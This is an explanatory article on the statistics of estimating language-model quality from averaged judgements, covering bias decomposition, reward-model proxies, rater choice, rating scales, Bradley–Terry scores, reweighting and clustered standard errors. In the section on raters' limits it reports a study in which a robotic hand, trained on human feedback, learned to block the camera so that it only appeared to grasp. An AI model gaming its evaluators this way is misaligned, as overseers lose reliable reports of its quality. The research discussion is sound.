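# Estimating model quality from average judgements when the true value cannot be observed

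## What an average of judgements estimates

For most tasks, evaluators cannot directly measure the quality of a language model's outputs, so they collect judgements instead. An evaluator draws a set of written prompts, runs the model on each one, asks a person or a second model to judge every output, and averages the judgements. A judgement may be a 1 for an acceptable output or a 0 for an unacceptable one, a rating on a scale, or a choice between two outputs. The evaluator reports the mean as an accuracy, an average rating or a win rate.

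*evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, describes a model evaluation as an experiment that yields a noisy estimate of a population quantity. It criticises the literature for treating the result as an exact measurement and reporting it without an error bar. However, an error bar covers only random sampling error. The evaluator also has to ask whether the population quantity is the quality that matters, because a mean can be very precise and still estimate something else.

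### The mean of randomly drawn judgements

In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) studied systems that summarise news articles and answer questions. A person's judgement of one output is partly random, because another rater, or the same rater on another day, might answer differently. The expected judgement of an output is the average that infinitely many raters would give it. The researchers wanted to know the average of these expected judgements over a system's outputs for every prompt in the population. When an evaluator treats such human judgements as correct, they are called the reference judgements, and θ (theta) is their expected value over outputs.

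The estimand is the exact quantity that the evaluator wants to estimate. Evaluators need to state it because one average can serve as an estimate of several things. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark, or standard test set, from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The same average can estimate either, with a different margin of uncertainty for each.

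An estimator is a rule that turns the collected judgements into a guess at the estimand. If the whole evaluation were repeated many times with fresh draws, the estimator's bias would be the gap between its average result and the estimand. An estimator with no such gap is unbiased. Its variance is the average squared distance of the results from their own mean. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in a single evaluation. For example, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates a standard error of 4 percentage points for a model that solves half the problems in a 164-problem coding test.

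Suppose now that the evaluator draws m outputs at random and obtains one human judgement of each, y₁ to yₘ. The plain average of these, the sample mean, is unbiased for θ, and the proof takes two lines:

E[yᵢ] = θ, because every output has the same chance of selection.

E[(y₁ + … + yₘ)/m] = (E[y₁] + … + E[yₘ])/m = mθ/m = θ.

The proof does not require the judgements to be independent. Chaganty and colleagues assume independence, but concede in a footnote that it is not quite true in practice because they did not control who annotated their data. If one strict rater happens to judge a quarter of the sample, the standard error grows, but the mean stays unbiased as long as the raters and the outputs each one saw were chosen at random.

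Random selection, however, is essential. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) derive the limits that a partial check places on overall accuracy without it. If an evaluator checks 200 of 8,000 outputs and finds 160 correct, at least 160 outputs are right and at least 40 are wrong, so the overall accuracy could be anywhere between 2% and 99.5%. Labels for 200 randomly drawn outputs are far more informative. Choi and colleagues tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with a complete answer key. They estimated the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by checking only a few of its answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. When they drew 200 answers at random within bands of the model's stated confidence, in proportion to the size of each band, the estimates showed almost no bias around the true accuracy of 80.54%, and the typical error was about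 2.5 points.

Chaganty and colleagues call the average of human judgements "the unbiased gold standard", but say it is often too expensive. They paid about $0.15 for the judgements on each summary, or about $0.40 if the worker also corrected the text. At those prices, judging 10,000 summaries costs between $1,500 and $4,000, and a developer who changes the system has to pay again. The average is unbiased because their paper defines the quantity being estimated as the expected human judgement, so their proof does not show whether people are right on average.

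### Why evaluators often cannot observe true quality

Let τ (tau) be the average true quality of a model's outputs, where true quality is the value the evaluator cares about. In a multiple-choice test, τ is the share of correct answers, which can be calculated from the answer key. Most tasks people give language models have no answer key, so τ cannot be observed directly.

Some questions have no answer key. Alexander and Kling (2026) argue in *Validity Without Ground Truth* that accuracy is undefined for questions such as what a policy is worth or how to weigh competing values, and that human answers are a weak substitute for it. They asked six models to advise households on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at a given annual tax. The two newest models passed every check from economic theory that the study could score, such as support falling as the tax rises. Yet the values implied by their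 advice averaged about four times the estimates from a survey of people for one model and six times for the other. Without a true value, we cannot tell whether the models or the respondents were further off. For subjective tasks such as recognising hate speech, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, allow the true label to differ from person to person.

In other fields, an answer key can be built, but it takes a lot of work. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) graded 4,530 free-text answers about solar cells against values computed from 45,441 experimental records. When the models acting as judges had to grade without those values, the strongest judge's agreement with the truth fell to 0.557 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It also accepted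 46.6% of the wrong answers that came from database queries. Few evaluators have tens of thousands of measurements, and a judge without them is a poor substitute for an answer key.

An output's true value can also take time to emerge. A rater can score investment advice within minutes, but the returns take years to arrive. Code that looks clean may contain a flaw that an attacker finds long after release. In both cases, the evaluator records whether someone approved of the output when it appeared and must wait to learn whether it did any good.

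Finally, raters may be unable to tell how good the work is. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes several cases. In one, researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who saw only a flat image. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as grasping it. In another, people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Casper and colleagues expect this problem to worsen as models become more capable than their raters, because nobody knows how to model the mistakes raters make on work beyond their ability.

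### Reward models as proxies

Developers face the same difficulty during training, when they need far more judgements than people can supply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first collect people's ratings of outputs or choices between outputs. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate those judgements by scoring an output given its prompt. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly.

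The training formula shows what a reward model learns. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use a common version. For each prompt x, a person has chosen one response, y_w, over another, y_l. Apart from a term that keeps the scores from growing too large, training minimises the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The expression shrinks as the score of the chosen response rises above that of the rejected one. Only the human choice enters it, and true quality appears nowhere. A reward model is therefore a proxy at two removes: it approximates human choices, and human choices approximate quality. Wen and colleagues write r* for the "golden" reward function that would score responses by their actual quality, and describe it as generally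 inaccessible.

If researchers knew the true reward function, they could evaluate a reward model by comparing the two directly. Casper and colleagues point out that developers mostly turn to reward modelling because they do not know the true function, so direct evaluation is impossible. Instead, developers usually train a language model against the reward model and ask people to rate its outputs. But human approval was also the training signal, so the failures of training and evaluation are correlated. For example, if raters favour a confident tone, the reward model learns to score confidence highly, the language model learns to sound confident, and the raters in the final evaluation approve.

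Researchers who want to study the gap have to construct a substitute for the true value. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on copies of the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels in each copy. They then used each model in turn as the golden reward function and the other nine as its proxies, which gave them 90 pairs with a known "truth". This design is sensible for studying how a proxy departs from its reference, but it cannot measure how far human choices depart from quality, because the substitute is itself a model fitted to preference labels.

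### Splitting the error into three parts

The same two removes appear whenever an evaluator reports an automated judge's average. Write p for the judge's expected score, meaning the mean it would give over the whole population of outputs. Then

observed mean − τ = (observed mean − p) + (p − θ) + (θ − τ).

This is an identity, since p and θ cancel on the right-hand side, and it holds for any judge and any task as long as all four quantities are on the same scale. (A reward model trained on comparisons needs converting first. Only differences between its scores reflect the human choices, so the raw score has no natural zero.)

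Suppose an automated judge marks 200 outputs as acceptable or not and accepts 148 of them, a mean of 0.74. Suppose also that the judge would accept 72% of all outputs, human raters would accept 66%, and 60% are truly good.

| Part of the error | Calculation | Size | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | 0.74 − 0.72 | 0.02 | More outputs |
| Judge's expected score minus reference judgement | 0.72 − 0.66 | 0.06 | A better judge, or a correction based on human labels |
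| Reference judgement minus true quality | 0.66 − 0.60 | 0.06 | Better reference judgements |

The evaluator sees only the 0.74. With 200 outputs, the standard error is about 0.03 and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.80. Intervals calculated this way would contain p in about 95 of 100 repeated evaluations. This one contains 0.72 but excludes both the human figure of 0.66 and the true figure of 0.60.

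Collecting more data makes this worse in one respect, because the interval narrows around the wrong number. With 20,000 outputs, the standard error drops to 0.003, but the combined bias stays at 0.12. The average squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, so a hundred times as many judgements reduce its typical distance from τ by only about 3%, from 0.124 to 0.120. Replacing the automated judge with human raters would reduce the error much more, because it would remove the bias in the middle row of the table, but a bias of 0.06 would remain.

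That remainder can come from ordinary human error. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues model the human rater as an imperfect instrument. If raters accept a share s of the truly good outputs and a share a of the bad ones, then θ = sτ + a(1 − τ). Raters who accept 95% of good outputs and 22.5% of bad ones turn a τ of 0.60 into 0.57 + 0.09 = 0.66. Errors can shift the average even when they have no common direction. Chew and colleagues start from the model that survey researchers and psychologists have long used, in which an observed answer equals a true value plus an error. Someone who watches three hours of television a day might report two hours on one occasion and four on another, and the average would be correct. With marks of 0 and 1, the average may not be correct, because an output that deserves a 1 can only be marked down. Raters who reverse one mark in ten at random would turn 0.60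 into 0.58.

If s and a are known, the evaluator can solve the equation for τ. If they are not, Choi and colleagues conclude that a single noisy label per output generally cannot determine the true accuracy without further assumptions, repeated labels or expert adjudication. Labelling more outputs once each does not solve this problem.

The parts of the error can also have opposite signs. In this example, a harsher judge that accepted 60% of all outputs would match τ exactly, because its error of −0.06 relative to the human raters would cancel their error of +0.06 relative to the truth. An evaluator who checked this judge against human labels would find it too strict and raise the estimate to 0.66, away from the true value.

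## Choosing what to average, over which outputs and which raters

An evaluator who reports that human raters accept 66% of a model's outputs also has to say which prompts the model answered, who the raters were, what question they answered and on what scale. Each choice changes θ, the expected reference judgement that the sample mean estimates. Evaluators should settle all four before collecting data, because after seeing the results they may be tempted to choose the definition that favours one model.

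### Prompts and raters

Prompts can come from real use, from a benchmark, or from people trying to provoke bad behaviour (adversarial prompts). If they fall into groups, then

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …,

where θₖ is the expected judgement in group k and wₖ is that group's share of the prompt population. Suppose raters accept 90% of model A's answers to ordinary requests and 50% of its answers to adversarial ones. For model B, the figures are 85% and 75%. A has the higher average if adversarial prompts make up less than a sixth of the population, and B has the higher average if they make up more. Collecting more judgements cannot settle which mix is right. A company with a public chatbot could take the mix from its own logs, while a team preparing for attacks would look at the adversarial figure alone.

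The choice of raters also determines what the average estimates. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) makes the rater population an explicit part of an evaluation's design. That population might be all of a system's users in one region, or only licensed radiologists. These groups may want different things from the same output, and the mean rating from one group does not estimate the mean from the other.

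*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) measured such differences among 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Participants talked to two anonymous models side by side about a topic they chose, then said which was better. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same two age groups.

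The researchers collected similar numbers of comparisons from each group, so sampling error probably does not explain why age mattered most. But younger and older participants may have asked about different things, so part of the gap could come from the prompts. The three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants, so they have an interest in showing that recruitment matters.

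### The question and the scale

Petrova and colleagues asked the same participants several questions about each pair of models. Ties made up 10% of answers about the overall winner and 65% of answers about trust, ethics and safety. xAI's Grok 3 ranked second for reasoning and eighth for communication style. An evaluator who reports that people "preferred" one model therefore needs to say in what respect.

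Raters may not separate two questions as the evaluator intends. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) studies sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, in Google's Gemini models. Five people rated 73 responses on two properties that the study treats as distinct. The study reports that the human raters did not distinguish between the properties, although four automated judges from three laboratories did.

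Information shown alongside an output can also affect how raters judge it. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), evaluators chose between two passages in Cockney dialect, one by a human translator and one by GPT-4. When the experimenters labelled GPT-4's passage as human work, the share of AI judges choosing it rose by 66.7 percentage points, to 89.7%. Human evaluators shifted by only 11.6 points.

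The choice of scale alone can change which model ranks higher. Suppose a rater scores two models' answers to the same three prompts from 1 to 5. Model A gets 3, 3 and 1, and model B gets 2, 2 and 5.

| Quantity | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 2.33 | 3.00 | B |
| Share of prompts won | 2/3 | 1/3 | A |
| Share rated 3 or higher | 2/3 | 1/3 | A |
| Share rated 2 or higher | 2/3 | 3/3 | B |

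The win rate counts only which answer is better on each prompt, so A's two narrow leads count for more than B's large one. The mean also reflects the size of each lead, so B's four-point lead on the third prompt outweighs A's two one-point leads. With a correct-or-incorrect scale, the result depends on where the rater sets the cutoff. If an answer rated 2 is useless in practice, A gives two usable answers and B gives one, but if only answers rated 1 do harm, B is the safer choice.

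### The objection to averaging ratings

Taking a mean assumes that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5, but ratings on a scale are only certain to be in order. If the rater in the table values answers rated 1, 2, 3 and 5 at 0, 1, 4 and 5 units, the order is unchanged, but A's three answers are now worth 8 units in total and B's are worth 7, so A has the higher mean.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, develop this objection using utility theory, the economic theory of preferences. They treat a system as a lottery over outputs and a rating as an estimate of the output's utility, meaning how good the rater perceives it to be. The mean rating then estimates the system's expected utility. Ranking systems by this mean matches a rater's preferences only if the rater satisfies the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

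- Completeness: the rater can compare any two systems, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a rater who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in the ranking, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: mixing the same third system into X and Y in equal proportion does not change which one the rater prefers.

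Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that independence often fails. A company might prefer model X to model Y, but if both began to produce the same share of offensive text, the company might be unable to use either. It would then be indifferent between them, although their expected utilities still differed.

Rounding can reverse a preference even if the steps on the scale are equal. Suppose a rater values outputs on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to a whole number. Every output from X is worth 2.95, which the rater records as 3. Half of Y's outputs are worth 2.1 and half are worth 3.1, which the rater records as 3 and 4. Y then gets a higher mean rating than X (3.5 against 3), even though X has the higher expected utility (2.95 against 2.60).

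Averaging across people adds another difficulty. Suppose the ratings in the table came from three people judging one prompt. Two prefer A by a single point, but the third uses the full width of the scale and prefers B by enough to outweigh them both. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a proof by Craig Boutilier of conditions under which averaging across people is valid. Each person's preferences must satisfy the continuity axiom, and everyone must agree on the best and worst possible outputs and give them the same two scores. An evaluator of machine translation can try to meet this last condition by showing raters a correct and an incorrect translation, but for stories there is no single best output to show.

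As an alternative, they propose system-level probabilistic assessment. Each rater reads several outputs from both systems and estimates, from 0 to 100, the chance that one system is the better writer. The evaluator averages these probabilities across raters and tests whether the average differs from 50%. Each rater decides how to weigh good outputs against bad ones, so the evaluator does not have to assume a rule for this.

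Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked 90 crowd workers to use both methods to judge stories by human writers and four sizes of GPT-3. They expected each model to beat the next smaller one, the human writers to beat the smallest model, and the human writers to tie with the largest. The new method's results matched all five expectations. Mean ratings on a 1-to-5 scale matched two, with the human writers 0.39 points below the largest model.

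This evidence favours the new method but is not conclusive. The expected results came from the models' sizes and earlier research, so they are not an independent measure of what these workers preferred. One of the five results was significant only at the 10% level.

There are also good reasons to keep the mean. In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's analysis, rounding can reverse a preference only if the two systems' expected utilities are within one scale point of each other, though they add that this is common because most new systems are small improvements. Their method gives the probability of a preference but not its size. A developer needs the size to decide whether a better system is worth its cost. They also report that when WMT, an annual machine translation competition, tried ratings from 0 to 100 in 2016, the resulting rankings correlated strongly with those from comparisons.

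Means also account for rare failures better. In the story experiment, each worker saw five outputs per system. If a system failed on one output in a hundred, only about 5% of workers would see a failure, and the others would judge the system without knowing about it. A mean over thousands of rated outputs includes failures in proportion to their frequency. When models differ only slightly, an evaluator can report the mean, the win rate and the full distribution of ratings, and treat the ranking as uncertain if they conflict.

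### When raters disagree for good reason

An output that every rater scores 3 has the same mean as one that half the raters score 1 and the other half score 5. If the output is a chatbot's answer to a question about religion, the split scores may indicate that it offends one group of users, which the mean would not show.

Majority voting can hide even more. If 60% of people would accept each of a model's outputs, the mean judgement is 0.60. With enough raters per output, an evaluator who first reduces each output to its majority label would report 1.00. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) notes that dataset builders commonly collect three to five responses per item and combine them into one before release, which removes disagreement that could show how subjective an item is. Some datasets keep every response.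 In DICES, 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, and D3code contains judgements of offensiveness from 4,309 people in 21 countries. With data like these, an evaluator can calculate a separate mean for each group of raters.

A single rater can also consider more than one answer reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call such rating tasks indeterminate. They compare forced choice, in which a rater picks one option, with response sets, in which the rater marks every option that seems reasonable. Suppose 30% of raters call a comment toxic when they have to choose, and 30% of the rest would have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer. Then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.51, so 51% of raters consider "toxic" reasonable. An evaluator who counts a comment as toxic at 50% would count this one as toxic under response sets but not under forced choice.

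We cannot infer this from forced choices alone, because many sets of underlying views would produce the same 30%. In the example, it is possible that none of the raters who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic".

Guerdan and colleagues studied the consequences with eight commercial models acting as judges on 11 rating tasks. On one task, rating the fluency of summaries, judges would also have accepted the positive option in 10% to 53% of their negative choices, depending on the judge. When the researchers selected a judge for this task by one measure of agreement with people's forced choices, the error in its estimate of the share of fluent outputs was 28 percentage points larger than the best available judge's. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume a range of values for people's response sets. Their results therefore show how large the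 error can be, but not how large it usually is.

The first recommendation is to give raters a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. If this is not possible, evaluators can collect response sets, although these take raters more effort. In the experiments, collecting both kinds of answer for a sample of 100 recovered most of the benefit.

### Win rates and Bradley–Terry scores

A win rate needs a named opponent. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that win rates do not give an overall ranking when models face different opponents. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each model i a positive strength λᵢ and assumes that

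P(i beats j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ).

Suppose model C has strength 2 and has been compared only with a model of strength 8, while model D has strength 1 and has been compared only with a model of strength 0.5. C wins 2/10 = 20% of its comparisons and D wins 1/1.5 = 67%, although C would beat D two times in three. The evaluator can recover the strengths by fitting all the comparisons together if some chain of comparisons links C's opponent to D's. Without that link, the evaluator cannot tell whether C and its opponent are stronger than D and its opponent.

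Only the ratios between strengths matter, because doubling every λ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. We can therefore infer from Bradley–Terry scores that one model usually beats another, but not that either is good. To make their scores easier to interpret, Petrova and colleagues report the expected number of points a model would get from playing each of the other 27 models once, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. This average gives every opponent equal weight, and adding a model to the list changes it.

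The formula also assumes that one number can describe each model. Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank three models A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two-thirds of comparisons. If each pair meets equally often, the fitted strengths are equal and the formula predicts 50% for every pair. All three predictions are wrong, and more votes would not improve them. Petrova and colleagues avoid part of this problem by estimating adjustments for age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

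The standard model also assumes that all comparisons are equally reliable. Aczel and colleagues instead assume that rater r makes an informed choice with probability qᵣ and otherwise guesses. With qᵣ = 0.5, a model that informed raters prefer 80% of the time wins only 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 65% of comparisons. In one test with unscreened raters, this version correctly ranked an original reference image first, while two other Bradley–Terry methods did not. The correction suits inattentive raters, but it can mislead when people have different tastes, because a careful rater from a minority group will often disagree with the fitted ranking, and the method may then give that rater's choices less weight.

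### Samples that nobody drew at random

All these quantities depend on the evaluator sampling fairly from the chosen prompts and raters, but much preference data comes from volunteers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for one. Petrova and colleagues criticise its reliance on anonymous, self-selected users, who may not represent the wider public.

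Reweighting can correct some of the resulting bias. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are under 40, but 800 of 1,000 volunteer ratings come from this group. The younger volunteers accept 640 of 800 outputs (80%), and the older volunteers accept 100 of 200 (50%). The raw mean is 740/1,000 = 0.74. Weighting each group by its share of users gives 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.65. This calculation, called post-stratification, applies the formula for θ at the start of this section to the measured group means.

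Reweighting works only if the volunteers in each group resemble the rest of that group. If the older volunteers are unusually enthusiastic and only 30% of all older users would accept the outputs, the true figure is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55. The reweighted estimate stays at 0.65 however many volunteers take part. If no older users volunteer, that group has no mean to reweight.

The weights also determine which population the estimate describes. Petrova and colleagues adjusted their results to match the US and British censuses. This suits a question about the general public, but a chatbot's users may be younger, and the developer would then need different weights. Census weights also cannot correct for differences between people who sign up for paid studies and people who do not. Reweighting is hardly possible for very small panels. *The Granularity Gap* had five raters, including the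 author and three of the author's relatives, and presents their ratings only as a consistency check.

Filtering can bias the sample of prompts in a similar way. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite benchmark questions in the styles of different people, then an automated check to test whether the correct answer still follows. Easier questions may pass more often, so the paper reweights the results by difficulty. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are easy and half are hard, and a model solves 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, for a score of 60%. If the check keeps 90% of the easy questions and 45% of the hard ones, the score rises to 67%. Reweighting brings it back to 60%, provided the remaining hard questions are as difficult as those removed.

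The mean can also shift when some outputs get more ratings than others. *Rent-a-RAG* (2026) tests watermarks for auditing systems that answer from retrieved documents. In one of its studies, five people rated 72 pairs of sentences. Two people rated each of the first two batches of 24 pairs, and one person rated the third. The study reports the plain mean of all 120 ratings, so the third batch contains a third of the pairs but has only a fifth of the weight. If the first two batches averaged 3 and the third averaged 4, the mean over ratings would be 3.20 and the mean over pairs would be 3.33. Averaging within each pair first would give every pair equal weight.

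Missing ratings are harder to correct because an output's quality may affect whether it gets rated. For example, raters might skip long, confusing answers, which may be worse than the rest. If raters judge 900 of 1,000 outputs and accept 720, the limits Choi and colleagues derive for a partial check put the mean for all 1,000 between 0.72 and 0.82. Reweighting by length narrows this range only if skipped answers are as good as rated answers of the same length. To avoid that assumption, the evaluator can draw a random sample of the skipped outputs and pay someone to rate the whole sample.

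## How many judgements are needed

For a given estimand, the standard error of the sample mean depends on the number of outputs, the number of judges, and how strongly the judgements are correlated. Depending on these factors, 200 judgements can give a standard error of 0.05 or 0.10.

### More outputs or more raters

Suppose an evaluator draws m outputs at random and gets k judgements of each, with a new rater for every judgement. Each judgement then has three parts:

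judgement = θ + (output's expected judgement − θ) + (judgement − output's expected judgement).

The variance of the second part across outputs is the item variance. The variance of the third part, averaged over outputs, is the annotator variance. Averaging k judgements of one output divides the annotator variance by k but leaves the item variance unchanged. Averaging over m independent outputs then divides both by m, so

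variance of the mean = item variance/m + annotator variance/(mk).

When crowd workers rated the overall quality of news summaries from 1 to 3, Chaganty and colleagues measured both variances at 0.28. With those values, 200 judgements give the following results:

| Outputs (m) | Raters per output (k) | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.0014 + 0.0014 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.0028 + 0.0014 | 0.065 |
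| 40 | 5 | 0.0070 + 0.0014 | 0.092 |

The annotator term is the same in every row because the total number of judgements is the same. The item term grows as the number of outputs falls, so one rater per output is always best if judgements are the only cost. With five raters per output, the evaluator would need 120 outputs and 600 judgements to get back to 0.053.

Several raters per output can be worth paying for when outputs are expensive. The cheapest number of raters is

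k = √[(cost of an output/cost of a judgement) × (annotator variance/item variance)].

If a long task costs $8 to run and $0.50 to judge, and the variances are equal, k is √(8/0.50) = 4. A budget of $1,000 then buys 100 outputs with four judgements each, for a standard error of 0.059. With one judgement each, it buys 117 outputs and the standard error is 0.069.

Extra raters also help when the set of outputs is fixed. If the evaluator only wants the mean for 40 particular outputs and has judged them all, the item variance does not add to the standard error. With five raters per output, the standard error is √(0.28/200) = 0.037, and only more judgements of the same outputs can reduce it.

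A third reason is to measure the annotator variance, which is impossible with one rating per output. Two ratings for each output in a random subset are enough, because half the average squared difference between the two ratings is an unbiased estimate of this variance.

To plan a study, an evaluator can solve the formula for the number of judgements. With one rater per output, a 95% margin of error of ±d requires about 1.96² × (item variance + annotator variance)/d² judgements. The summary example would need about 215 judgements for a margin of ±0.10 and 860 for ±0.05. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates how far automated scores can reduce such numbers.

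### Measured variances and prices

Chaganty and colleagues published their variances in 2018, for summarisation and question-answering systems that are now long out of date:

| What workers judged | Annotator variance | Item variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency of a summary | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.23 |
| Lack of redundancy | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Overall quality | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Editing needed to fix a summary | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
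| Answer correct according to any source passage | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Average correctness across passages | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.91 |

For the editing measure, workers corrected each summary and the researchers recorded how much it changed. The paper reports that this cut annotator variance threefold compared with ratings, based on the ratio in the last column, which fell from 1.00 to 0.36. The raw variance fell fourfold, but the two measures use different scales, so the ratio is the fairer comparison.

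Editing had lower variance than rating but cost more overall. For the same precision relative to the item variance, the number of judgements needed is proportional to one plus the ratio, so editing needs 1.36/2.00 = 68% as many judgements as rating. But editing costs $0.40 per summary and rating costs $0.15, so the total cost of editing is about 80% higher. Judgements of answers also cost $0.40 each. Chaganty and colleagues add that a less noisy question is useful only if it still measures the quality of interest.

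Some of their other findings may be more useful today. Ratings varied more between workers on a five-point scale than on a three-point scale. Making workers correct the summaries also reduced the variance of their ratings and discouraged careless work.

### Strict and lenient raters

The formula above assumes a new rater for every judgement, but most studies use a few people who each judge many outputs. Some are stricter than others. If R people share the work equally and their average severity varies, then

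variance of the mean = item variance/m + severity variance/R + remaining annotator variance/(mk).

The middle term does not depend on the number of outputs. If five people do all the rating and their severity has a variance of 0.04, this term is 0.04/5 = 0.008, and the standard error cannot fall below √0.008 = 0.089 however many outputs they judge.

In the summary example, suppose that 0.04 of the annotator variance of 0.28 comes from severity. Each row of this table describes 200 judgements of 200 different outputs:

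| People | Outputs judged by each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 0.103 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.058 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.053 |

An evaluator who treated the five people's judgements as independent would report about 0.053, roughly half the true figure. Spreading the same number of judgements across 50 people would remove most of the extra error, although each new person may need training. The severity term applies when the raters stand in for a wider population, so it disappears if the evaluator only wants to know what these five people think. It also largely cancels in a paired comparison, where the same people judge both models.

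Pandita and colleagues studied what happens when evaluators ignore these links between judgements. They created artificial evaluations by resampling real datasets with replacement (bootstrapping). One simulated model gave responses from the same distribution as the human reference, and the researchers randomly altered 30% of a second model's responses. They looked for the smallest number of judgements needed to distinguish the two models with a statistical test.

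The researchers resampled DICES, a set of conversation safety ratings, in two ways. One drew raters separately for each conversation, which broke the link between ratings by the same person. The other kept each person's ratings together. One of their eight measures was the average gap between a model's distribution of labels for a conversation and the human distribution. For this measure, keeping the ratings together raised the best number of raters per conversation from 40 to 100, although 1,000 judgements were enough in both cases.

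Another dataset contained 107,620 social media comments in batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch. Keeping the batches together raised the best number of raters per comment from 9 to 20 and doubled the judgements needed from 500 to 1,000. Across all eight measures, the number of judgements needed rose two- to fivefold.

Pandita and colleagues conclude that dataset builders should consider using more raters per item. This is compatible with the advice to use one rater per output when estimating a mean. Four of their eight measures compare distributions of labels, which a single rating cannot show. When they reduced each comment's ratings to the most common label and measured accuracy, one rater per comment was best with or without the batches. In DICES, everyone rates every conversation, so the only way to add people is to add ratings per conversation. An evaluator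 who wants a mean can instead add people by giving each one fewer outputs. The numbers are rough because the researchers tested only a few values above ten raters.

### Prompts from the same source

Outputs can also be related through their prompts. A reading test may ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such tests. If yᵢ is the judgement of output i and ȳ is the mean, the formula is

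clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/m²) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)],

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum covers every ordered pair of different outputs from the same source. If outputs from the same source tend to be good or bad together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions about 20 passages, five per passage. It gets every question right for ten passages and every question wrong for the other ten. The ordinary standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05. There are 20 × 5 × 4 = 400 ordered pairs of different questions on the same passage, and the product of the two scores' deviations from the mean is 0.25 for each pair. The clustered standard error is therefore √(0.0025 + 400 × 0.25/100²) = 0.112. Twenty independent questions would give the same standard error, because the four extra questions on each passage add no information.

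Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models on three tests. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

Evaluators can estimate the effect in advance. If each source supplies V outputs, and ρ is the correlation between judgements of two outputs from the same source, the variance is larger than for independent outputs by a factor of about

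1 + (V − 1)ρ.

Survey researchers call this the design effect. It also applies when some raters are stricter than others, if we treat each rater as a source. In the example with five people, ρ = 0.04/0.56 = 0.071 and V = 40, so the design effect is 3.8. Multiplying 0.053 by √3.8 gives 0.103, as in the table above.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested such predictions on GSM-Symbolic, a maths benchmark that generates many variants of each problem from a template. For a small maths model, scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across repeated draws. With 100 problems from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. A pilot on other questions gave a ρ of 0.74, so the formula predicted that the spread would grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77. The measured factor was 3.52. The prediction was too low because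 the formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The pool was small, and the 100-template draws used up much of it, so their scores varied less than expected. Correcting for this raised the prediction to 3.49.

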